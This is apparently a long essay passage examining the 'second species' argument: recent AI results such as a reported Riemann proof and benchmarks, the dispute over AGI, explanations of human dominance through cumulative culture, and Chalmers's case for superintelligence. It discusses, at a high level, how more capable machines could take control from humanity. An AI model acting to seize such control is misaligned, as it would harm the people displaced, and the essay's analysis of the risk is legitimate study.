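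Few people had expected this so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) thinks people will look back on the proof as the moment when they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work.

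There is reason for more caution, because a mathematician and a machine produced the proof together, and a human may also have been close. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though he says it is far from ready and has a number of problems.

De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They think a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from, which the AI proofs have not been. This is a good reason for mathematicians to feel that their work on the problem has only begun, but it doesn't make the machine less able. Anyone who wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true now knows, and a system that reaches a goal by a route people can't follow is more worrying for the second species argument than one whose route they can follow.

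The proof's wider importance depends on how far the ability behind it extends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", including making better AI. Mathematics suits machines because millions of attempts can be checked automatically with little effort. Williams considers whether this skill may hardly transfer to anything else, so that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

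Physics is a partial test of this, because its calculations have definite answers but fewer automatic checks along the way. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from experts in fields ranging from fluid flow to quantum gravity. One problem is to adapt a published calculation about black holes in a five-dimensional universe to four dimensions. An author of the original work needed about a day, and other experts would have needed several. Two of the weaker AI systems simply used the five-dimensional formulas.

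OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run its own code, got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under three dollars each. Without the web it still got 46, which suggests it had memorised much of the research literature. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' own solutions. They conclude that the best systems calculate as well as world experts do in their own specialities, and have a breadth no individual can equal.

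Chandra and colleagues also acknowledge what they did not test. Each system attempted the set only once. The problems apply known techniques to new cases, and someone had already decided that each could be solved and was worth solving. In their experience, AI systems asked to propose problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting, and are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with a simpler one that is still worth solving. They say they cannot quantify this impression, but it would help explain why, as of October 2026, AI had produced several notable breakthroughs in mathematics but none in theoretical physics.

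### AI and easy questions

The same models fail at things most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on questions such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture had no steam rising from them, or what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign was. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and the questions in a family differ only in details such as names or layout. On a single try, the five best models answered between 96 and 98 percent correctly. But Kelly and colleagues calculated that these five would get all four questions in a family right four times running, or 16 correct answers out of 16, an average of 86 percent of the time.

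Some fall is inevitable, because small error rates add up. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8 percent of the time on single tries. If its errors had been spread at random, it would have got all 16 right in about 70 percent of families. It did so in 92.4 percent, because its failures were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

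These figures are weaker evidence that AI is still below human level than they appear. Four people answered one question from each family, once each and without tools, and were right 90.8 percent of the time. Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on single tries. The comparison isn't exact, since the models' scores cover all the questions, but Kelly and colleagues built the exam in a way that should have favoured the people. They kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, then dropped those that fewer than three of the four people had solved. Nobody asked the people for 16 correct answers in a row. A person who made random errors at the rate seen in the exam would manage it about 21 percent of the time, though human errors surely cluster too.

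The pattern of mistakes is better evidence than the totals. Before the hardest questions were removed, people had done best on questions about pictures (84 percent) and worst on mathematics and rule-following (76 percent). Models scored 83 percent on pictures and 98 percent on mathematics. The hardest task for people was logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. Kelly and colleagues traced 73 percent of the models' wrong answers to errors of visual perception, and more time to reason helped much less with these than with text. So neither people nor models are better at every task, even among tasks chosen for being easy.

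### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

Nine months before the Riemann proof, four academics argued in *Nature* that machines had reached human-level intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) think people should judge machines as they judge each other, from conversation and problem-solving, and by no stricter a standard. No person is free of error or competent at everything, so general intelligence cannot require either. Johnson, who described the argument for their university, explains that they sort the evidence into tiers. The lowest includes ordinary conversation and the next includes doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. Models had reached both by early 2026. The highest tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which hardly any humans achieve. The Riemann proof is a strong candidate for this tier,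 at least in mathematics.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that tests of particular skills tell us little about how a system copes with anything new. They describe an experiment in which models and people judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models still answered confidently. They also play down AI's mathematical results, arguing that these recombined known techniques and that some of the problems were still open only because few people had tried them. That was a reasonable view of the results they had then, but it doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. Their doubts about reliability have held up better, as the mugs and neon signs show.

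Philosophers have mostly attacked the inference from behaviour to intelligence. In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin imagines a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible message. The table would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that good answers and intelligence are different things, and he considers it irrelevant that the table would be larger than the visible universe. He may be right about the ordinary meaning of "intelligence", but the second species argument is about what a system can achieve, and a table with a winning reply to every human plan would be as formidable as a mind. How a system works still matters for predicting what it will do, since people can't safely assume that something unlike them will succeed and fail where they would.

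Will Conner, another philosopher in the same discussion, makes an objection more relevant to the argument. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in response to new situations and pursue them, and he thinks Chen and colleagues dismissed this idea too quickly in *Nature*. They compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent while only answering questions. If they are right, this kind of intelligence can exist without the large-scale goals that Ngo thought a dangerous system would need, so they could be right about AGI without humans being any closer to losing control.

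Others reject the comparison altogether. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, finds faults in the *Nature* argument, such as a slide from "general intelligence" to the more loaded "artificial general intelligence", but its main objection is that the question is a bad one. Metzl, in *Smarter machines are going to need wiser humans*, calls AGI "BS" because the term suggests a single ladder, with machines a few rungs below people and climbing. The results from late 2026 do fit badly on a ladder and are easier to describe one ability at a time. Machines are ahead of nearly everyone in some areas that people used to regard as the height of intelligence.

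### What can be said now

AI can now outdo the best humans at hard intellectual work. Calculators and chess programs had already beaten people at narrow tasks, but those could be called mechanical. Research mathematics and expert calculation across all of theoretical physics are harder to dismiss that way, even if people still choose most of the problems.

People disagree about whether any existing system is as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks, and more test scores alone are unlikely to settle the question. The answer is probably yes if the tasks are questions that can be written down and marked. It is much less clear if they include what Fletcher and Khan call open-world competence, such as coping with conflicting goals, partial information and unwritten rules that change without warning. Most jobs involve a good deal of both kinds of task.

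The claim still holds for humanity as a whole. Nobody knows of an animal, an extraterrestrial or a machine that is better at virtually everything than people with all their institutions and tools. AI has not yet matched humans by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard of sustaining a technological civilisation, because people still build the power stations, mine the metals and run the factories on which every model depends. People have therefore never dealt with anything smarter than humanity, and their best evidence of what that would be like is how they came to dominate other animals.

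## Why do humans dominate other species?

A species can dominate other species by taking a large share of the world's food and land, or by being able to decide what happens to those species. Humans do both, though they dominate large animals much more completely than small ones.

### What human dominance consists of

By weight, humans make up 36 percent of the world's mammals, and their livestock and pets make up another 59 percent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Wild mammals, on land and in the sea, make up the remaining 5 percent. Dogs alone weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. The wild share is uncertain because researchers have population counts for only about 6 percent of land mammal species. But the counted species account for most of the weight, and better counts are unlikely to bring the share near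 10 percent.

Most of this imbalance is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined. Wild mammals have since fallen to about 60 million tonnes, while people and domesticated mammals have grown to about 1,100 million, according to the Weizmann Institute, where the research took place. Our World in Data reports that the weight of wild mammals has fallen by roughly 85 percent over the past 100,000 years, but *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that the starting figure is very uncertain.

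Humans have less dominance over small creatures than over large ones. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) reports that wild land animals, most of them insects and other invertebrates, outweigh humans about ten to one. Bacteria and similar microbes weigh about 200 billion tonnes, more than 400 times as much as humanity. Humans do travel much more. If we multiply each group's weight by the distance it covers in a year, the human total is about 40 times that of all wild land mammals, birds and land arthropods combined. This movement does not give humans control over other species, however. Humans have eradicated smallpox, but malaria, which mosquitoes spread, still kills about 600,000 people a year. People could not eliminate soil bacteria, and would starve without them.

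The fate of the largest land animals suggests that humans could decide the future of other species long before they had farms or writing. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) count 57 species of plant-eating mammal that weighed a tonne or more, of which only 11 survived to the year 1000. Most of Australia's large animals disappeared between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. Extinctions in the Americas began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago, Madagascar's came about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand's about 600. Where no earlier human relatives had lived, the well-dated extinctions all happened around or after the time modern humans arrived.

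The main alternative explanation is climate change at the end of the last ice age. Svenning and colleagues reply that many earlier ice ages did not selectively kill off large animals. Elephants or their relatives had lived through severe swings in climate for 18 million years in Europe and 16 million in North America before they vanished from both. Bergman and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, used DNA to reconstruct the population histories of 139 surviving large species. They found declines in 91 percent of them, in a pattern that the spread of humans explains better than climate does.

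Whether humans caused these extinctions is still disputed. *Destructive by nature?* (2025) points out that archaeological sites with remains of these animals are rare, and that two recent modelling studies reached opposite conclusions. Lemoine, Svenning's co-author, led the one that found humans responsible. Archaeologists have found no kill sites in Australia. A cut on an extinct kangaroo's bone had seemed to be evidence of butchery, but *Australia’s First Peoples* (2025) concludes that people probably made it after the bone had dried out or fossilised, perhaps while collecting fossils. Even so, climate does not easily explain why large animals died out in one region after another, each time about when people arrived, and as recently as 600 years ago in New Zealand.

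### Reasoning or culture?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks humans dominate because they can work out cause and effect and cooperate to use what they learn. His paper *The cognitive niche* (2010) builds on an idea from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism, and that organism is better off keeping it. Prey evolve speed, armour and poisons, and predators evolve ways to overcome them, but each step takes many generations. A human can invent a trap in an afternoon, and prey can defend themselves against it only by evolving.

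Pinker illustrates this with how the Yanomamö people of the Amazon hunt armadillos, which live in long burrows. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a kind of insect that gathers at its entrance. They light crust from old termite nests, which burns slowly and gives off thick smoke, and fan the smoke into the burrow. When smoke comes out of other entrances, they seal them, then put their ears to the ground and dig where they hear the animal move. On one hunt this failed several times, so a man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear where the tunnel ran. They found the armadillo on the next dig.

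Pinker's account also helps explain why humans have so little control over microbes. An elephant takes decades to produce a new generation, but some bacteria can divide in twenty minutes, so they can evolve resistance to a new antibiotic within a few years.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, agree that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and at reasoning about causes, but they don't think this explains human success, because nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one difficult place. They ask the reader to imagine being stranded on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic in November. To survive, you would need to know that caribou skins taken in autumn make the best clothing, and how to sew boots with a waterproof stitch. Because there are no trees, you would need to carve a soapstone lamp and burn seal fat in it with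 a moss wick. You would also need a bow, which the local Inuit made from driftwood, horn and antler, with a web of sinew lashed to its back to stop it breaking.

Boyd and colleagues attribute such skills to cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that people build up over generations and that no individual could invent alone. Each generation copies what works, makes small changes and keeps the better ones. Chimpanzees and other animals also have traditions, but these consist of behaviors an individual could learn alone, or combinations of a few such behaviors.

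Pinker describes the armadillo hunt as partly inherited and partly improvised, and thinks language and cooperation made intelligence more valuable by letting people share what they knew. Boyd and colleagues reply that saving people the effort of learning for themselves isn't enough to make a group better off. Suppose a hunter who finds out for himself where the seals are gets 10 units of food but uses up 3 in the search, leaving 7. The first people to copy him keep all 10, so copying spreads. But as more people copy other copiers, more of their information is out of date. Copying stops spreading when the average copier gets only 7, and by then everyone is only as well off as before anybody copied. Copying helps the group as a whole only if it does more than save effort, for instance by letting people start with a bow that their grandparents had already improved.

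### Toddlers and apes

If humans have more general intelligence than apes, even young children should do better at every kind of mental task. If humans' special talent is for learning from others, children should pull ahead of apes on social tasks before they do on other tasks. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested these predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours spread over several days. The physical tasks included keeping track of a reward as it changed places, choosing the larger of two amounts and using a stick to pull in something out of reach. The social tasks included copying a solution they had been shown, using a hint to find a hidden reward and working out what a person was trying to do.

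The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 percent of the physical trials right, and the orangutans about 59 percent. The chimpanzees were better than the children at using the stick and at adding up quantities. In the social tasks, the children got about 74 percent right and both ape species between 33 and 36 percent. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans are not just generally more intelligent apes. They think children have an early talent for absorbing what their group knows, and that most of the abilities that set adult humans apart develop from it.

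The comparison may be unfair to the apes, because a human ran every test. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) reports that chimpanzees are better at finding hidden food when the experimenter competes with them for it than when the experimenter helps by pointing to it. Bolder apes also did better on Herrmann's physical tasks, so the scores partly reflect temperament. But when other researchers retested some chimpanzees on most of the tasks two years later, the chimpanzees' overall performance was about the same.

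A bigger problem is that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their mental development ahead of them. Human adults would presumably do far better than any chimpanzee on the physical tasks, and we can't learn from a test of toddlers whether that advantage comes from culture or from a brain that takes longer to mature. Schubiger and colleagues also note that, across primate species, brain size predicts an overall score on many different tasks, which fits the idea of general intelligence better than Herrmann's results do.

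MacLean (2016) separates the question of how culture made humans more capable from the question of how humans became so cultural. Even if culture explains everything people can do that chimpanzees can't, that leaves open why chimpanzees never built up a similar culture. The difference could be a human talent for social learning, as Herrmann and colleagues think, or better reasoning. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) give more weight to the social life of hunter-gatherers, who share camps with unrelated people and often move between camps, so ideas from many groups can combine.

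### Stranded explorers and lost tools

In 1845 John Franklin sailed from Britain with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage. His expedition had a large library, food for three years and better equipment than any British polar expedition before it. Ice trapped the ships off King William Island, and all 129 men died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. Inuit had been raising children in that region for at least 700 years, as Boyd points out in *Culture*. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He learned from the Inuit how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dog sleds, and he and his crew survived. *Cultural evolution* (2015) describes other explorers who could not hunt, find water or make fire in places where foragers had done so for centuries.

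Franklin's men were presumably no less intelligent than the Inuit, so intelligence can't explain why one group lived and the other died. But other differences between the groups may have affected their survival. Franklin's men may have had lead poisoning from their tinned food. There were also 105 of them still alive when they abandoned the ships, whereas the Inuit hunted in small groups and Amundsen had only six men with him.

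The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland provide better evidence, because they lost their own knowledge while living in their homeland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 reported that the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows or three-pronged fishing spears. Without these tools, they could not hunt caribou and caught few of the plentiful fish in their streams. They remembered that the tools had existed but could not work out how to make them. Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862 and showed them how, and the Polar Inuit took up the tools at once. Their population, which had been falling, then began to grow.

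The loss of tools in Tasmania is more famous and more doubtful. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Aboriginal Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than mainlanders, and archaeologists have found bone tools and fish bones in older layers but not in recent ones. Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that the population, a few thousand people, had become too small to keep its more difficult skills. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, and the average skill changes in each generation by

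β × (ln N + 0.577) − α

- N is the number of people who learn from each other, and ln N is its natural logarithm.
- α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, so it is larger for difficult skills.
- β is how much copies vary. The more they vary, the better the chance that somebody surpasses the person they copied.

Suppose that for some difficult skill, α is nine times as large as β. The skill then improves only in populations of more than about 4,550 people. A population of 4,000 would gradually lose the skill, while one of 10,000 would get better at it, even though the people in both are equally intelligent.

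Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for the foods they lived on, so they may have stopped making tools they didn't need. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected that the model requires learners to seek out the most skilled person in the whole population, whereas children in many small societies learn mainly from their parents. They also found that archaeological and ethnographic evidence did not support a general link between population size and complex tools. Henrich and others disagreed, and the dispute remains open. In any case, there were enough Tasmanians to live successfully on the island for thousands of years after the sea cut them off.

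### Experiments with groups

In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues used a computer game to test the effect of group size. Players watched demonstrations of how to make an arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. They then made their own in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, where they could see what the other members had made. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned, improved the tools more often and were more likely to keep making both.

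In experiments that Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues published the following year, beginners learned to use image-editing software from people who had just learned it, and the next group then learned from them. Over ten generations, skill improved steadily when learners could study the work of five people, but not when they could see only one person's work. A second experiment started with people trained to tie difficult knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster when learners had only one person to copy.

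However, Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen found no benefit from larger groups in a 2010 experiment in which people made paper aeroplanes. The groups in all these experiments were tiny compared with any real society, and the participants already shared a modern education. The experiments show that group size alone can cause skills to be lost or gained, but not whether this happened in Tasmania.

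Derex, Boyd and others tested the main disagreement with Pinker more directly in 2019. If people invent tools by reasoning about causes, some of them should understand why their tools work. The experimenters gave people a wheel with four weights that could slide along its spokes, and asked them to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. Each person made several attempts and passed the results to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels got considerably faster, but the last people in the chain understood the physics no better than the first.

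Outside the laboratory, too, people often follow good practices without knowing why they are good. Pregnant women in Fiji avoid certain kinds of fish that can contain dangerous toxins, but they give different reasons for avoiding them. Bitter manioc contains cyanide, and people make it edible by soaking and toasting it for a long time. As Richerson and Boyd explain in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020), amounts too small to taste can do serious harm over the years, so someone who cut the process short because it seemed unnecessary would notice nothing wrong. This may be why children who watch an adult open a puzzle box copy even the obviously pointless steps, while chimpanzees mostly skip them and get the reward sooner.

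Human reasoning still matters, as it did in the invention of the kayak rudder. In the 1820s, Inuit hunters in Greenland wanted to shoot from their kayaks, which veered off course whenever they put down the paddle to aim. A respected hunter, Jens Reimer, fastened a wooden plate to his kayak's stern in imitation of the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters made crude copies and, embarrassed by them, hid them below the waterline, where they turned out to keep the kayak straight. The rudder began with Reimer's reasoning, but its final design also depended on the younger hunters' embarrassment and fifty years of small improvements.

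The recent growth of human power strongly suggests that individual intelligence alone cannot explain it. Human brains can hardly have changed since 1850, but the total weight of people and their domesticated mammals has grown more than fivefold. Farmers made this growth possible with new fertilisers, better crops and machines that run on fossil fuels, and no single person could have invented all of those. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich add in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently, human tools were not obviously more complex than things made by animals with limited mental abilities. The larger difference was that culture can produce useful new designs far faster than genes can.

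Premise 2 of the second species argument, that humans dominate because of their cognitive abilities, is therefore true only if those abilities include learning from other people. A human alone is not much of a threat to a forest full of gorillas, but is a much bigger threat with a chainsaw that other people designed and built.

### Elephants, moths and horseshoe crabs

AI Impacts' objection that elephants don't dominate moths is easier to answer if culture matters this much. Elephants don't build on one another's discoveries over generations to gain more control over their surroundings. Elephants and moths also hardly compete for anything. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports that ravens did about as well as great apes on a version of Herrmann's tests, but neither ravens nor great apes dominate other species the way humans do. If intelligence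 brings dominance only past a certain level, that level may be the one needed for cumulative culture.

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) accepts that humans dominate the planet but doubts that general intelligence is a good way for a species to last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, compared with roughly 300,000 for *Homo sapiens*. Mass extinctions have not favoured clever animals either. After an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, small animals that could eat many things and shelter underground or in water had the best chance of surviving. Studies of living mammals have found that species with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they breed more slowly. Humans are also the only species to have created threats to their own existence, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

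Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. Klotz compares a whole group of related horseshoe crab species with a single human species. Primates as a group have lasted tens of millions of years, and many simple animals, such as trilobites, died out. Large-brained mammals are at risk today mostly because of people, so the threat to them is partly evidence of what human intelligence can do to other species. Klotz also concedes that no animal in an earlier mass extinction was intelligent enough to see an asteroid coming and do something about it.

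Klotz chooses persistence because it applies equally to bacteria and humans, and because an extinct species can't achieve anything else. It is a sensible way to judge whether intelligence is good for a species in the long run. But the second species argument is about control, and surviving for a long time doesn't give a species control over others. Horseshoe crabs have survived for 450 million years, yet drug companies catch hundreds of thousands of them every year and take some of their blood to test vaccines and other medicines for contamination. Whether the crabs survive the next century depends far more on people than on how long they have already lasted.

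Klotz's strongest point is that a species that might destroy itself is not fully in control of its future. He thinks even an AI whose aims matched human ones could create similar dangers, because any mind able to reshape its surroundings can do so in ways it fails to predict. But if a more intelligent machine took control and then destroyed itself, the people it had displaced would not benefit, just as human extinction would not bring back New Zealand's giant birds.

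### A new intelligence that can learn from human culture

If Pinker is right, the advantage of inventing new methods depends partly on how quickly others can respond. Mammoths could do almost nothing about a new kind of spear, but people can invent defences, and may be able to fix a newly discovered weakness in their computers within days. A machine that was somewhat better at reasoning would therefore have much less of an advantage over people than people have over animals. But if it could invent new methods far faster than people could respond, people would be in much the same position as the mammoths.

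Boyd and colleagues' explanation suggests that a brilliant machine with no access to human knowledge would fare about as well as Franklin's crew. Today's AI models are more like Amundsen, since they are trained on an enormous amount of human writing. They still lack much of what people learn by watching and doing, such as how to tell from the colour of sea ice whether it will hold your weight. Unlike gorillas, which could never learn from human discoveries, people can learn from a machine's discoveries, at least the ones they can understand.

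A sufficiently capable machine might not depend on human culture for long, because it could reach the point where people had little left to teach it. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026) argues that learning from others is most useful to agents of middling ability. Copying helps little when everyone in a population knows very little or when everyone can easily work things out alone.

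If AI systems also share what they learn with one another, Henrich's formula suggests both a strength and a weakness. Exact copying would reduce α to zero, so even a small population would never lose skills the way the Polar Inuit did. It would also reduce β to zero, because exact copies don't vary, so any improvement would have to come from deliberate invention. In an experiment that Derex and Boyd published in 2016, members of fully connected groups, who could all see each other's work, quickly settled on the same solutions. Partly connected groups kept a wider range of ideas and reached complex solutions that the fully connected groups never found. AI systems that always adopted the best answer any of them had found might run into the same problem, unless some of them kept working on worse answers.

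## Can machines become smarter than humans, and is there a ceiling?

Machines already outdo the best people at some intellectual work, but premise 3 of the second species argument requires them to exceed humans at whatever lets humans dominate other species. That seems to include planning, invention and learning from others. No existing machine clearly meets this requirement, so the case for the premise depends partly on arguments about what is possible.

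### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split the claim that machines will far surpass people into three premises:

- Equivalence: people will build an AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
- Extension: once such an AI exists, one more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow.
- Amplification: after that will come an AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

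He allows centuries for equivalence and decades for each of the other two. In all three cases, he assumes that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead, prevents people or machines from using their abilities.

Chalmers argues that machines can match human intelligence partly because evolution produced it without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to do it much faster. Evolution may have needed enormous luck, though. Our own existence tells us little about the odds, because even if intelligent life arises on only one planet in a trillion, its inhabitants will find that it arose on theirs. But engineers don't have to repeat that history, because they can study working brains and train machines on what people have written. Chalmers also argues that the brain is a machine whose parts obey physical laws, so a close enough simulation of it would behave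 as intelligently as a person.

Extension matters most, because equivalence alone gives us only machines as intelligent as ourselves. Chalmers thinks people will probably reach human level by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Reproduction is not extendible, he notes, because parents produce human-level intelligence but better sex would not make their children much more intelligent. Simulating brains has a similar drawback, since a more accurate copy of an ordinary brain would be no more intelligent than the original. If people reach human level by machine learning, however, he expects that they will soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning.

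In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) questions whether machine intelligence would grow exponentially. He notes that progress on learning algorithms had been slow and difficult, and that an algorithm often reaches a level at some task beyond which no amount of tuning helps. He adds that being good at a task is different from being good at improving how you learn. People find it much easier to get better at chess than at learning in general. Walsh still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

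Progress since then has favoured Chalmers on extension. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing needed to match a landmark image-recognition program of 2012 has fallen about threefold a year. Computing per dollar has also grown about 1.5-fold a year and spending on chips 2.5-fold, so the three trends together increase effective computing roughly tenfold a year. Until recently, people made nearly all of the improvements in algorithms, so Walsh may be right that a machine can excel at a task without being able to improve itself. But extension only requires that somebody can improve the machine. Human level was not a natural stopping point in chess or Go either, where programs went straight past the best players using much the same methods that had brought them level.

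Amplification depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, a hundred generations will multiply intelligence by almost 14,000. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain will never much exceed 21 percent. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. How quickly amplification might happen is a separate question. The second species argument doesn't require a gap as large as that between people and mice.

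These percentages assume a scale of intelligence. After hearing Chalmers present the argument in a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the IEET website that Chalmers refused to define his levels of AI and gave no reasons for his premises. In his paper, Chalmers partly answers both complaints. He gives reasons for his premises and shows that the argument can work without an overall measure of intelligence. It requires only that some ability, perhaps programming, helps its possessor create systems with more of that ability, and that other abilities people care about rise with it.

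### Room above the human brain

A human brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Engineers can fill a warehouse with computers and build a power station next to it. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while processors run at billions of cycles a second, about ten million times as fast. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 120 metres per second, while optical fibre carries them at about 200 million metres per second.

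These comparisons overstate the machine's advantage, because 86 billion neurons work at once and a processor does very little in one cycle. Total calculations per second are a fairer measure. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) cites estimates that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 calculations per second. A single AI chip can now do about 10^15, though at low precision and using about 700 watts, and large data centres contain more than a hundred thousand such chips. The brain is still far more energy-efficient, but no law of nature limits a machine to the computing power of one brain.

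More computing power does not automatically produce more intelligence. Walsh borrows an example from the novelist Vernor Vinge: a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Hutter agrees that humans are more intelligent than dogs but not faster. Given the physical facts, a machine could have far more computing power than a person, but someone still has to find algorithms that use it well.

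Even if evolution can't produce minds smarter than ours, that limit wouldn't apply to engineers. Miles argues for such a limit in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, and claims it holds on any planet. He says complex thought needs large groups, and once culture rather than kinship holds those groups together, natural selection no longer rewards extra intelligence. This is doubtful, since people in large societies still differ in how many children they have. But if Miles is right, his argument would help Chalmers, who thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached an upper limit on intelligence. Human intelligence would then be the level at which selection stopped working, rather than the highest level possible.

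### What digital minds can do that brains cannot

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems, all of which grow as computers improve. Four of them would help even a single system:

- Input and output: a language model can take in several books in seconds, while a person needs hours for each.
- Processing speed: its owners can run each step faster, or run more steps side by side.
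- Memory: it can memorise large parts of the internet, and its working memory can be far larger than a person's.
- Movement between machines: it can transfer to a newer computer, perhaps even while running, or spread itself over several different kinds.

Exact copying and shared experience let many systems benefit from what one has learned. It takes well over a decade to train a surgeon, and the next surgeon takes just as long. Once a machine has learned a trade, its owners can copy it, memories included, onto as many computers as they can afford, and pause or restore any copy. Copies can also share what they learn, and those with the same design can do so by averaging the changes each makes to its weights, as if a thousand people spent a day at a thousand different jobs and woke up with some experience of all of them. Sharing has limits, because a record of someone else's decisions may not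 show which actions caused the results.

Copies are also likely to get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues give what they call a conservative estimate that the cost of a fixed piece of AI work will fall fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

Genewein and colleagues concede that digital machines have some disadvantages too. Analogue hardware could in principle use less energy, and a digital system has to convert signals between analogue and digital whenever it deals with the physical world. They also discuss an argument by Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, that people benefit from being poor at communicating. We can exchange only a few words a second, so we have to form simple, deep models of the world and of each other, which a machine that can send and receive everything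 may never need to do. Training on human writing seems to give machines many human concepts anyway, but Genewein and colleagues aren't sure that this is enough. Today's models also have trouble learning continually, handling very long tasks and planning robustly.

Together these advantages make the argument depend somewhat less on extension. A machine only as clever as a good engineer, but running a hundred times as fast in a million cooperating copies, could outperform any organisation people have ever built, at least on work the copies could divide among themselves.

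### Gödel's theorem

Some critics believe that machines cannot even match the human mind. One well-known argument starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, in which theorems follow from axioms by fixed rules. Gödel showed that if such a system can do basic arithmetic and never contradicts itself, one can construct a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". The system cannot prove it, so the sentence is true.

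The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that minds must be more than machines, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A machine follows fixed rules, so there is a sentence that it can't prove, but Lucas held that a human can see that the sentence is true. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument and proposed that the brain uses quantum processes that no computer can reproduce.

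The usual reply is that a human can see the sentence is true only by assuming the system never contradicts itself. Given the same assumption, the machine can reach the same conclusion. Nobody could be sure of that assumption for a system as complicated as a mathematician's whole mind. Mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege had spent years deriving arithmetic from logic when Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that his axioms led to a contradiction.

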